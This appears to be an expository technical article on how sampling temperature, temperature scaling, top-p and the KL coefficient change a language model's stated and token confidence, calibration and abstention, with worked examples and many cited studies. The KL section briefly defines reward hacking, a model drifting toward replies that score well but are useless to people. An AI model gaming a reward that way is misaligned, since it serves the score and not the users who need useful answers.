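# How Inference-Time Settings Change a Language Model's Confidence and Self-Doubt

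## What confidence means in a language model and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it first computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, giving token k the probability pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zₖ is that token's logit. Software then picks a token, often at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each layer of the model also computes long lists of numbers, called internal activations, which are used to produce the logits. In a chat product, the conversation begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator that users normally do not see.

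After training has fixed a model's weights, an operator can still change how randomly it samples its output, its system prompt, when outside software withholds an answer, and even its activations. Each of these settings can alter how sure the model sounds, how often it replies "I don't know" and how readily it abandons an answer. Judging whether such a change is an improvement requires care, because researchers use "confidence" to mean at least five different things.

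### Five things that go by the name of confidence

Token confidence is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. For a multiple-choice question, this can be the softmax probability of the letter "B". For a longer answer, researchers usually combine the token probabilities, for instance with a geometric mean, so that long answers do not score low merely because of their length. Many providers do not release these probabilities, so outsiders have to use stated confidence, the number or label a model gives when asked how sure it is. Kumaran (2026) points out in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that stated confidence is the only measure available for many deployed models.

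Hedged wording ("probably", "I think") is vaguer than a numerical probability. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to mark the lowest and highest probability that a hedged answer conveyed to them. The English speakers' ranges averaged about 23 percentage points wide, so converting "likely" to exactly 0.7 loses much of what readers understand by it.

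Sampling consistency measures how often a model gives the same answer when it is asked a question repeatedly with random sampling. If seven out of ten runs agree on an answer, that answer scores 0.7. The final measure is behaviour, meaning whether the model answers or abstains, and whether it keeps or revises an earlier answer.

These measures can disagree about a single easy question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters was asked to name the element with the symbol Ti. It answered titanium under all ten wordings of the instruction, so its agreement across wordings, a measure closely related to sampling consistency, was perfect. Its token confidence stayed between 0.79 and 1.00, but its stated confidence was 1.00 under five of the wordings and 0.00 under the other five. Under one wording, token confidence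 was 0.99 and stated confidence was 1.00, yet P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct, was 0.08. A hedge such as "I believe it's titanium" could accompany any of these values.

A model's behaviour can also be inconsistent with its stated confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. In a separate prompt, the models could answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. Under those rules, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should never pass. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they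 had stated 90 or more.

Stated confidence tends to be too high. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above token confidence for the same answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two measures of how good a model's confidence is. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

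The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size: ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|. A score of 0 is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

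Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It states 90% confidence on five answers, four of which are right, and 70% on the other five, two of which are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 30 points, which average to an ECE of 0.20. There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the same in 10 and lower in 2. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. Lowering every confidence by 20 points would reduce ECE to 0.10 and leave AUROC unchanged. If instead the wrong answer at 90% swapped confidences with a right answer at 70%, AUROC would improve to 0.92, but ECE would worsen to 0.30.

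| | Right answers at each confidence level | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Answered with a cut-off at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 of 5 at 90%, 2 of 5 at 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 5, of which 4 right |
| All lowered by 20 points | 4 of 5 at 70%, 2 of 5 at 50% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 | none |
| Two answers trade places | 5 of 5 at 90%, 1 of 5 at 70% | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 5, all right |

Lowering every confidence score halves the expected calibration error (ECE) but leaves the ranking unchanged. Lowering the scores by another 20 points would return ECE to 0.20, this time because of underconfidence. The trade greatly improves the ranking but worsens ECE. The Brier score improves by the same amount in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them on its own.

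The Brier score combines calibration, sorting (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones), and a term for how mixed the outcomes are. Ghosh and colleagues measured these parts separately on 842 questions. Recalibrated stated confidence had about half the expected calibration error (ECE) of sampling consistency (0.033 against 0.068), but also half the sorting power, and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). It had stayed close to the models' average accuracy, like a weather forecaster who predicts the yearly average every day. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the opposite failure, in which someone states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one, which ranks the answers perfectly but is terribly calibrated.

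AUROC can also show what a confidence score predicts. Kumaran had four models answer questions and state their confidence, then choose whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. When confidence was stated on a scale of verbal labels, it predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. For token confidence, the median difference was 0.02. Stated confidence therefore seems closer to a readiness to commit to an answer than to an estimate of being right. A setting that changes it may change the model's decisions without changing how accurately the model judges its own answers.

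### What a change of setting can do

A setting that alters confidence can have three effects, alone or in combination. It can improve discrimination, so that the confidences of right and wrong answers move further apart and AUROC rises. It can shift all confidences by the same amount, which keeps the answers in the same order. For a system that answers only above some confidence level, a uniform shift has the same effect as moving the cut-off. In the table, lowering all confidences by 20 points leaves no answers at the 80% cut-off, and lowering the cut-off to 60% restores the same five answers. Finally, the setting can change only the wording, adding "I'm not certain, but" to the reply while token confidence, sampling consistency and the decision to answer stay the same.

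A uniform shift in confidence can't pick out the wrong answers, but it can still be useful. If a model states 95% and is right 70% of the time, users are better off seeing the lower number. Researchers often make such corrections afterwards, for example by temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single number fitted on labelled data. A stricter cut-off for answering is also sensible where a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal.

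*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) defines epistemic humility as the willingness to recognise, act on and communicate one's own uncertainty. The paper tests AI agents, which are models that work with tools over many steps, on tasks with and without conflicting evidence. One of its scores combines precision (the share of flagged tasks that really contained a conflict) with recall (the share of conflicts that the agent flagged). An agent loses precision if it flags every task and recall if it flags none.

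Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make the same point with a model that assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper also simulates how weak discrimination between right and wrong answers affects abstention. Published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In the simulation, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining means discarding 52% of the right answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85. The share discarded falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95.

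They propose more modestly that hedges should reflect how likely the model is to repeat its answer if asked again, whether or not the answer is true. That is probably easier to achieve, but it doesn't address cases where a model is consistently wrong, which are the errors users are least able to spot.

### The measurement is itself a choice

All of these numbers depend on how the model is asked. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that models use only a few values of the usual 0–100 scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Switching to a 0–20 scale improved the match between confidence and correctness in every model tested, on a measure that adjusts for task difficulty. The gain for GPT-5.2 was small, from 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 means that confidence uses all the available information. The format can also determine whether a model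 states any confidence at all. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), models replied "N/A" in 331 of 1,260 cases when asked for a percentage, but still picked a category when offered categories.

Measuring calibration also requires choosing what confidence should match. If a model gets a question right in 70% of runs, the target could be 0.7 for every run, or 1 for correct runs and 0 for incorrect ones. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the first capability calibration and the second response calibration, and prove that the expected Brier scores differ by exactly the variance of correctness across runs. In this example, a constant confidence of 0.7 has a perfect expected score of 0 for capability calibration and 0.21 for response calibration.

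Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on eleven models. A confidence score is robust if it stays the same when the prompt's wording changes but its meaning doesn't, stable if it stays the same when the answer's wording changes but its meaning doesn't, and sensitive if it changes when the answer's meaning changes. Most methods were robust and stable, but most were barely sensitive. For stated confidence, robustness (where 1 means no change) averaged 0.986 when the researchers reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they reworded the question about confidence, so the titanium case is extreme. The lack of sensitivity is more worrying. When asked which lens is thicker at its edges, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave a confidence of 1.00 for the wrong answer, "convex", and 0.00 for the right one, "concave".

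A confidence score can do well on standard measures even if it doesn't depend on the answer. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score based only on how hard each question was reached an AUROC of 0.83 with almost no calibration error. A respectable AUROC may therefore come from telling easy questions from hard ones, which helps in deciding when to abstain but not in choosing between two candidate answers to the same question.

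Token confidence also depends on the protocol, although it looks more objective than a number the model writes. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer when they measured its token probabilities. They used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Mean token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Token confidence also became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both cases, which was better than token confidence after the bare question but worse after the original prompt.

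Most of the difference came from the instruction. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's turn to the model's had little effect, but asking for only a short answer was enough by itself to eliminate the advantage of stated confidence. The effect also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters, though in multiple-choice format the ranking changed much less and the top method never changed. Kim and Kang recommend that studies report the full prompt, how they combine token probabilities, the rule for marking answers correct, and a ranking measure alongside ECE.

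They also warn that a threshold or correction fitted under one prompt does not carry over to another. Rewriting a system prompt may therefore change token confidence sharply while every answer stays the same. A threshold that used to withhold a tenth of the answers could then withhold half of them, or none.

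## Sampling temperature

Sampling temperature, or T, controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Before applying the softmax, the software divides every logit by T, which gives token k the probability

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a temperature of T = 1, the model samples from its original probabilities. Lower values concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and as T approaches 0, the model always picks the most likely one. Higher values spread probability more evenly, and at very high values a nonsensical token is almost as likely as a sensible one.

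The order of the tokens never changes. The ratio between the probabilities of tokens a and b is exp((zₐ − z_b) / T), which equals their ratio at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T. If a is likelier than b at one temperature, it is likelier at all of them. (The KL coefficient β divides a reward in much the same way that T divides a logit.)

Suppose a model has answered a question and, at temperature T = 1, states its confidence as "95" with probability 0.9 and "60" with probability 0.1, or odds of 9 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds become 9², or 81 to 1, and the probability of "95" rises to 0.99. At T = 2 they become √9, or 3 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.75. Over many runs, mean stated confidence is 94.6 at T = 0.5, 91.5 at T = 1 and 86.3 at T = 2. "95" is the most likely statement at all three temperatures, so a user who asks only once will usually not notice the difference.

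Many systems combine temperature with top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. With p = 0.8 and T = 1, "95" alone meets the threshold, so "60" never appears. If the software applies temperature first, the result is the same at T = 1.5, but just above T = 1.58 the probability of "95" drops below 0.8, and the share of runs that give "60" jumps from zero to a fifth.

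Changing the temperature keeps the tokens in the same order on each question, but it can change the order of answers across questions. Suppose the model behaves as above when its answer is right, but when its answer is wrong, it writes "95" with probability 0.6 and "60" with probability 0.4.

| T | Mean stated confidence, right answers | Mean stated confidence, wrong answers | AUROC of a single statement |
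|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 94.6 | 84.2 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 86.3 | 79.3 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 81.3 | 78.2 | 0.54 |

Near T = 0 the model writes "95" every time, so its stated confidence doesn't indicate whether its answer is right. At T = 5 the number is mostly noise. Averaging several statements per question would remove much of that noise and help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because mean confidence is higher for right answers at every temperature except the lowest.

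### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling uses the same formula as sampling temperature, but it corrects the probability a system reports for its text instead of changing the text. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularized the method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which studied image and document classifiers. The analyst takes examples with known answers, finds the single T that makes those answers most probable, and uses it on new cases.

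Suppose a classifier chooses between two options, always with 90% confidence, but is right 75% of the time. The best temperature is 2, because it turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1. The classifier still gives the same answers but now reports 75% confidence.

Temperature scaling repairs calibration by moving confidences towards the observed accuracy. With two options, it cannot improve discrimination, because it applies the same increasing function to every confidence. At T = 2, for example, 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.90 becomes 0.75 and 0.60 becomes 0.55. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the confidences, which does not change.

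With three or more options, changing the temperature can slightly change how questions rank by top probability. For example, a model might give the options in one question probabilities of 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24, and those in another 0.50, 0.50 and almost zero. The first question has the higher top probability, but at T = 2 it falls to 0.42, while the second question's stays at 0.50. Such swaps depend on how the model spreads the remaining probability, and fitting a single temperature for calibration can do little to make them rank right answers above wrong ones.

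*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found that temperature scaling barely changed how well a model's confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones. The study tested seven models as judges, which read two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. It used JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs with one correct response each, and measured confidence by the highest token probability. Temperature scaling changed AUROC by 0.014 in one model and by less than 0.006 in the other six. Confidence separated the verdicts poorly even before scaling, with AUROC values between 0.44 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

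### When the logits are too far apart

Temperature scaling also works only when a model's confidences differ from one another. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer four sets of multiple-choice questions with a single letter and recorded that letter's probability. Many instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, though Mistral's models were a notable exception. Among reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, gpt-oss and Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread the probability over several letters.

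Müller and colleagues call the collapse polarisation and distinguish it from overconfidence, in which scores are too high but may still rank answers usefully. Polarised scores are nearly identical, and Müller and colleagues argue that no later correction can recover the lost information.

Suppose a model chooses between two letters, its choice always leads by 20 logits, and it is right 70% of the time. A temperature of about 24 turns every confidence into 0.70, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Now suppose the lead is 22 logits when the model is right and 18 when it is wrong. A temperature of 10 gives confidences of 0.90 and 0.86. But if the system saved only the original probabilities as 32-bit numbers, both round to exactly 1, and no temperature can separate them.

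Stated confidence can fail in the same way. To scale it, an analyst converts the number to log-odds, divides by T and converts back, so that at T = 2 a stated 95% becomes 81%. But the log-odds of 100% are infinite, so dividing them by T changes nothing. This is a problem for models that often state exactly 100%, as Dai and Wang found with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The analyst can replace 100% with 99% before scaling, but those answers will all still have the same confidence.

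### Stated confidence barely moves

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested sampling temperature on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training in predicting real events. The prompts asked for a short answer and the probability that it was correct, described a scoring rule based on the Brier score that rewards honest probabilities the most, and usually included news articles. The researchers ran 296 questions ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, for a total of 29,600 runs, and used another model to identify answers that meant the same thing.

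Up to about T = 1.6, accuracy stayed within a point of 37% and mean stated confidence stayed near 50%, so the model was about 13 points too confident at these temperatures. Its ECE remained between 0.11 and 0.15 over the whole temperature range. But sampling consistency fell from 66% at T = 0.2 to 30% at T = 2.0, and the average number of different answers per question rose from 1.9 to 3.5.

Accuracy can hold steady while agreement falls because a model that used to repeat one wrong answer may start giving several different wrong answers. Lucky correct answers on some questions may also have offset losses on questions the model usually got right. The averages don't show which of these happened.

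Another experiment by Sarfati and colleagues suggests why stated confidence stayed flat. They inserted an empty reasoning block to make a larger model from the same family (32 billion parameters) answer immediately. They compared its mean stated confidence on each question with the confidence it stated after reasoning normally. The rank correlation was 0.90 on the main test set, with no systematic shift up or down. Stated confidence on these questions seems to depend mostly on the prompt, which temperature does not affect, and only a little on the sampled reasoning.

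Temperature still affects which number the model samples, but its effect on the mean is limited. In the example with "95" and "60", raising T from 0.5 to 2 lowered the mean by about 8 points. If the alternative had been "85" instead of "60", the mean would have fallen by only 2.4 points.

This kind of stability isn't desirable, because the forecaster's average confidence was the same whether most of its runs agreed or disagreed. A classifier using the forecaster's internal activations, however, produced better calibrated estimates.

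Yang and colleagues tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b at the developers' recommended temperatures (0.6, 0.7 and 1.0), at half those values and at a quarter. They took questions from TriviaQA (trivia), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (exams in many subjects), and ran each question 100 times to estimate the model's accuracy on it. Mean accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points.

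Mostly the same questions were also hard or easy at each temperature. The rank correlation of per-question accuracy between the recommended temperature and the lower ones was at least 0.92 on trivia and at least 0.85 on the exams. It was lower in mathematics, at 0.64 to 0.87, but the models got 93% to 96% of mathematics answers right, so there were few hard questions to rank.

Yang and colleagues asked each model how likely it was to answer a question correctly, without showing it an answer, and compared the reply with the model's measured accuracy. Most Brier scores hardly changed with temperature. The clearest exception was gpt-oss-20b on trivia, where the score for stated confidence worsened from 0.120 at T = 1.0 to 0.163 at T = 0.5 and 0.186 at T = 0.25.

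Part of that change comes from a shift in the accuracy that confidence is scored against. At low temperatures a model repeats its answers more, so its accuracy on each question moves towards 0 or 1, and a middling confidence is further off. Confidences drawn at random also scored worse, rising from 0.264 to 0.289, and that rise is a bit more than a third of the model's own.

Much of the rest looks like a shift in the overall level of stated confidence. Yang and colleagues also corrected the stated numbers with isotonic regression, which used separate training questions to fit a non-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy. After that correction, the three scores were 0.081, 0.082 and 0.098. The correction therefore removed almost all the harm from halving the temperature, but some remained at a quarter of the recommended value.

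### Sampling consistency depends on the temperature

Temperature affects sampling consistency much more directly, because it controls how much repeated answers vary. Suppose a model gives three one-token answers to a question with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at T = 1. The leading answer's probability rises to 0.66 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.42 at T = 2. A system that accepts answers with a consistency of at least 0.6 would accept the leading answer at T = 0.5 and reject it at T = 1, although the model's knowledge is the same. When a model reasons before answering, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and small differences early on can lead to a different conclusion.

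Agreement between repeated runs can help distinguish a model's well-learned answers from its guesses only at intermediate temperatures, where well-learned answers stay the same despite the added randomness and guesses vary. Near T = 0, all the runs agree on every question, including the ones the model gets wrong. At very high temperatures, hardly any two runs agree on anything.

In the forecasting sweep, mean consistency was 29 points above accuracy at T = 0.2 and 3 points below it at T = 2.0. If consistency is read as a probability, the same model appears badly overconfident at T = 0.2 and slightly underconfident at T = 2.0. The two averages must be equal at some temperature in between, but that would not show that the answers with high consistency were the right ones.

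Radharapu and colleagues tested temperatures from 0 to 1.5 to find the best setting, using sampling consistency as the measure of confidence in each verdict. Calibration was worst at T = 0. For most judges, it was best at T = 0.7 and declined above that. The researchers also varied the number of runs from 5 to 30 and got the best results with 10.

Even after tuning, with ten runs at T = 0.7, consistency had a higher ECE than stated confidence in six of eight models on a set of judgments with known right answers. For the Llama judge with 70 billion parameters, ECE was 0.208 for consistency and 0.131 for stated confidence. On JudgeBench, consistency was too high for the Llama judges and too low for the Qwen judges. Raising the temperature reduces agreement, so an increase that helped the Llama judges would probably make the Qwen judges worse. An operator would have to tune each model separately,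 on labelled data.

Müller and colleagues got a more favourable result in a second experiment, in which they sampled ten long answers to each science and mathematics question and compared four ways of estimating confidence. Only consistency was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values, and P(True) was polarised because the token probabilities it relies on were polarised. However, they used the same temperature throughout the experiment, so we can't tell from it how much the good calibration depended on temperature.

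Raising the temperature is a poor way to fix mistakes that a model makes consistently. A temperature high enough to make the model often deviate from a highly likely wrong answer will also make it deviate from right answers that are no more likely.

### What happens at high temperatures

High temperatures tend to break a model's output before they make the model usefully unsure. Sarfati and colleagues' forecaster began to produce malformed replies above about T = 1.6. At T = 2.0, the software could find an answer in only 92% of replies, and accuracy had dropped to 33%.

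Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested 12 models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5.0. They asked for one random number from a named probability distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a given mean, and checked whether 1,000 separate replies followed that distribution. They use "calibration" to mean this fit rather than the match between confidence and accuracy.

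For most models, the share of replies containing a valid number stayed high up to T = 1.5 and then fell sharply. GPT-OSS-20B's share fell sooner, from 99% at T = 1 to 78% at T = 1.5 and 18% at T = 2. At T = 3 no model exceeded 30%, and at T = 5 almost no replies were valid.

Raising the temperature made the usable numbers fit the requested distribution only slightly better. Baldelli and colleagues measured the distance between the samples and the requested distribution as a fraction of the width of that distribution's middle 90%. For Qwen3-14B, this error was 0.246 at T = 1 and 0.209 at T = 3. Two forms of extra training on the task reduced it to 0.097 and 0.116 with no change in temperature. Even when the researchers picked the best temperature for each prompt in hindsight, 10 of the 12 models without this training did worse than both of their trained versions.

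Their explanation is that temperature can flatten or sharpen a model's existing preferences but cannot move probability to outputs that the model ranks low. The same limit applies to confidence. If a model ranks a confidence rating of "95" above "60" on a question it will get wrong, no temperature will make "60" more likely than "95". A higher temperature will produce "60" more often, but it will also do so on questions the model gets right.

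## The KL coefficient and its equivalent at decoding time

The KL coefficient, written β, limits how far preference training can move a model away from its starting point. Developers choose β before training, and nobody can change it afterward. However, an operator who has the models from before and after that training can approximate a different β while generating text.

### The objective and its optimum

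Preference training starts from a reference model, which developers have usually already trained on example replies. They show people pairs of replies, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to give preferred replies higher scores. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), is zero when both models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. Without this penalty, the model can drift towards replies that score well but are useless to people, which is known as reward hacking.

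The best possible distribution has a simple form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β), and Z(x) makes the results sum to one. Training only approximates this distribution, because the network has to represent it in its weights.

Suppose the reference model gives an assertive reply with probability 0.4 and a hedged one with probability 0.6, and the reward is 1 for the assertive reply and 0 for the hedged one. At β = 1, a model that matches the reference has an average reward of 0.40 and no KL penalty. A model that is always assertive has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.92, for a net score of 0.08. The optimum is to be assertive 64% of the time, which gives a reward of 0.64 and a penalty of 0.12, for a net score of 0.52. The optimal assertive share is 52% at β = 2 and 83% at β = 0.5. None of these figures would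 change if the assertive reply were false, because the reward does not depend on whether the reply is true.

A reward that took truth into account would have a very different effect. The last two columns of the table show the case where an assertive answer earns an extra point if it is right and loses a point if it is wrong.

| β | Assertive share if the reward ignores truth | Right answers, if the reward depends on truth | Wrong answers, if the reward depends on truth |
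|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 52% | 52% | 29% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 83% | 8% |

Lowering β therefore amplifies whatever the reward favours. It makes the model more assertive in all its answers under the first reward, while under the second it makes assertiveness a better sign that the answer is right.

A very high β restores the reference's 40% and 60%, whereas a very high sampling temperature would make the two replies equally likely. Changing β can also change which reply is more likely. In this example, the assertive reply becomes more likely than the hedged one once β falls below about 2.5.

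In practice, β is usually much smaller than in the table. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give typical values of 0.01 to 0.1. They calculate that if 80% of raters prefer one of two replies, β is 0.1, and the reference model is equally likely to give either reply, the optimal model gives the preferred one 99.9999% of the time. They expect such a model to have high token confidence in almost everything it writes, whether or not the text is accurate. A training run may not reach this optimum.

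As β approaches zero, only the reward matters. Any mixture of equally rewarded responses then earns the same, so *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) goes too far when it argues that reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, and no term that encourages variety, has an optimum that puts all probability on a single correct response. But nothing in the objective favours keeping any probability on responses that earn less, even when the model has little basis for choosing between them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts.

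### Approximating a different β at decoding time

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed how to approximate training with a different β by combining two existing models. Call the model trained at β π_β. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives exp(r/β) = Z · π_β / π_ref, so the two models together already contain the reward. Training at β/λ instead would multiply the reference by exp(λr/β), which is the same expression raised to the power λ. The constant Z drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, which leaves

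π_{β/λ} ∝ π_ref^(1−λ) · π_β^λ

In logarithms, this is a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities, with weight λ on the trained model and 1 − λ on the reference. λ = 0 gives the reference, and λ = 1 gives the trained model. At λ = 2, the mixture goes past the trained model, as if developers had halved β. In the example above, mixing the reference with the model trained at β = 1 gives an assertive share of 52% at λ = 0.5 and 83% at λ = 2, the same shares that training at β = 2 and β = 0.5 would give.

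The formula applies to whole replies, but computing it for every possible reply is infeasible, so Liu and colleagues apply it one token at a time. Both models process the same text, and the next-token distribution is the softmax of λ times the trained model's logits plus (1 − λ) times the reference's. This is exact for one-token answers, such as the letter in a multiple-choice question, if training reached the optimum. It is approximate for longer replies, because the exact probability of the first token depends on everything that could follow it.

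For example, suppose both models begin a reply with "The" half the time and with "I" half the time, and agree on everything after "The". After "I", the reference continues with "think" 90% of the time and "know" 10%, and the trained model does the reverse. At λ = 2, the exact formula gives "I know" a probability of 89%. The token-by-token version gives it 50%, because mixing two models that agree on the first token leaves the probability of "I" at 50%. The gap is much smaller at λ = 0.5, where the exact formula gives 19% and the token-by-token version gives 25%.

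To test the approximation, Liu and colleagues trained summarisation models at several values of β and compared them with mixtures at the matching λ. A judge model rated both sets of summaries similarly, even when λ was well above 1. The researchers also checked whether each model gave higher probability to the summaries that people preferred. On this measure, the gap between the mixtures and the retrained models widened as λ increased.

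In another experiment, a model had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding any of its own. In the published examples, the mixture added claims when λ was close to zero and kept to the list at λ = 2. At λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word, and its output was partly incoherent. Liu and colleagues did not measure calibration or abstention in any of their experiments.

Mixing requires the logits of both models, so it is mostly limited to models with published weights. It also doubles decoding time and memory. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids the extra time and memory by training one model to imitate the mixture, but changing λ then requires more training.

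### Why preference training raises confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies. The researchers added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to each reply in pairs that people had already ranked. When two copies of the same reply differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, whether the reply was good or bad. When the worse reply had high confidence and the better one had low confidence, the models chose the worse reply much more often than before.

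This matches the first reward in the table, which is higher for assertive answers whether or not they are true. Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training. On a set of common-sense questions, stated confidence was spread over the scale before this training and clustered near the top after it. When they trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, accuracy generally improved, but the ECE of stated confidence rose and its AUROC fell. The fall in AUROC shows that training did more than raise every confidence score by the same amount.

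Leng and colleagues then corrected the reward model so that it favoured high confidence only on the better replies. On school mathematics, the larger model's ECE was 6.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary PPO, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. The correction left the KL penalty in place, so at least part of the overconfidence came from the reward.

Training without human preferences can have a similar effect. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that reinforcement learning with a reward only for correct answers harms calibration because it does not penalise guessing. Adding a reward for accurate stated confidence improved calibration. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a calibration reward lowered ECE without raising AUROC. The model shifted its stated confidence among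 a few common values so that the average was about right, but it did not learn to give lower values to its wrong answers.

The choice of training algorithm can also affect calibration. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict outcomes that depend partly on chance, such as the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the predictions overconfident, while PPO and another method produced well-calibrated ones. GRPO scales each reward by how much rewards vary within a group of replies to the same prompt, and removing that step fixed the overconfidence.

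### The rise in token confidence is mostly uniform

The damage to token confidence looks more like a uniform shift. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) used 500 multiple-choice questions to compare four families of open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, before and after preference training. It defined overconfidence as the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy. Overconfidence rose in all four families, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy fell by only 0.005.

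Moon then applied temperature scaling separately to each version. The preference-trained versions needed higher temperatures because their original probabilities were sharper, meaning preference training had made the models surer of nearly everything. For the OLMo 2 family, the fitted temperature rose from 1.49 to 2.66. After this correction, the ECE of the preference-trained version differed from that of its predecessor by between −0.015 and +0.006, depending on the family. Preference training had also barely changed AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, with differences between −0.016 and +0.007.

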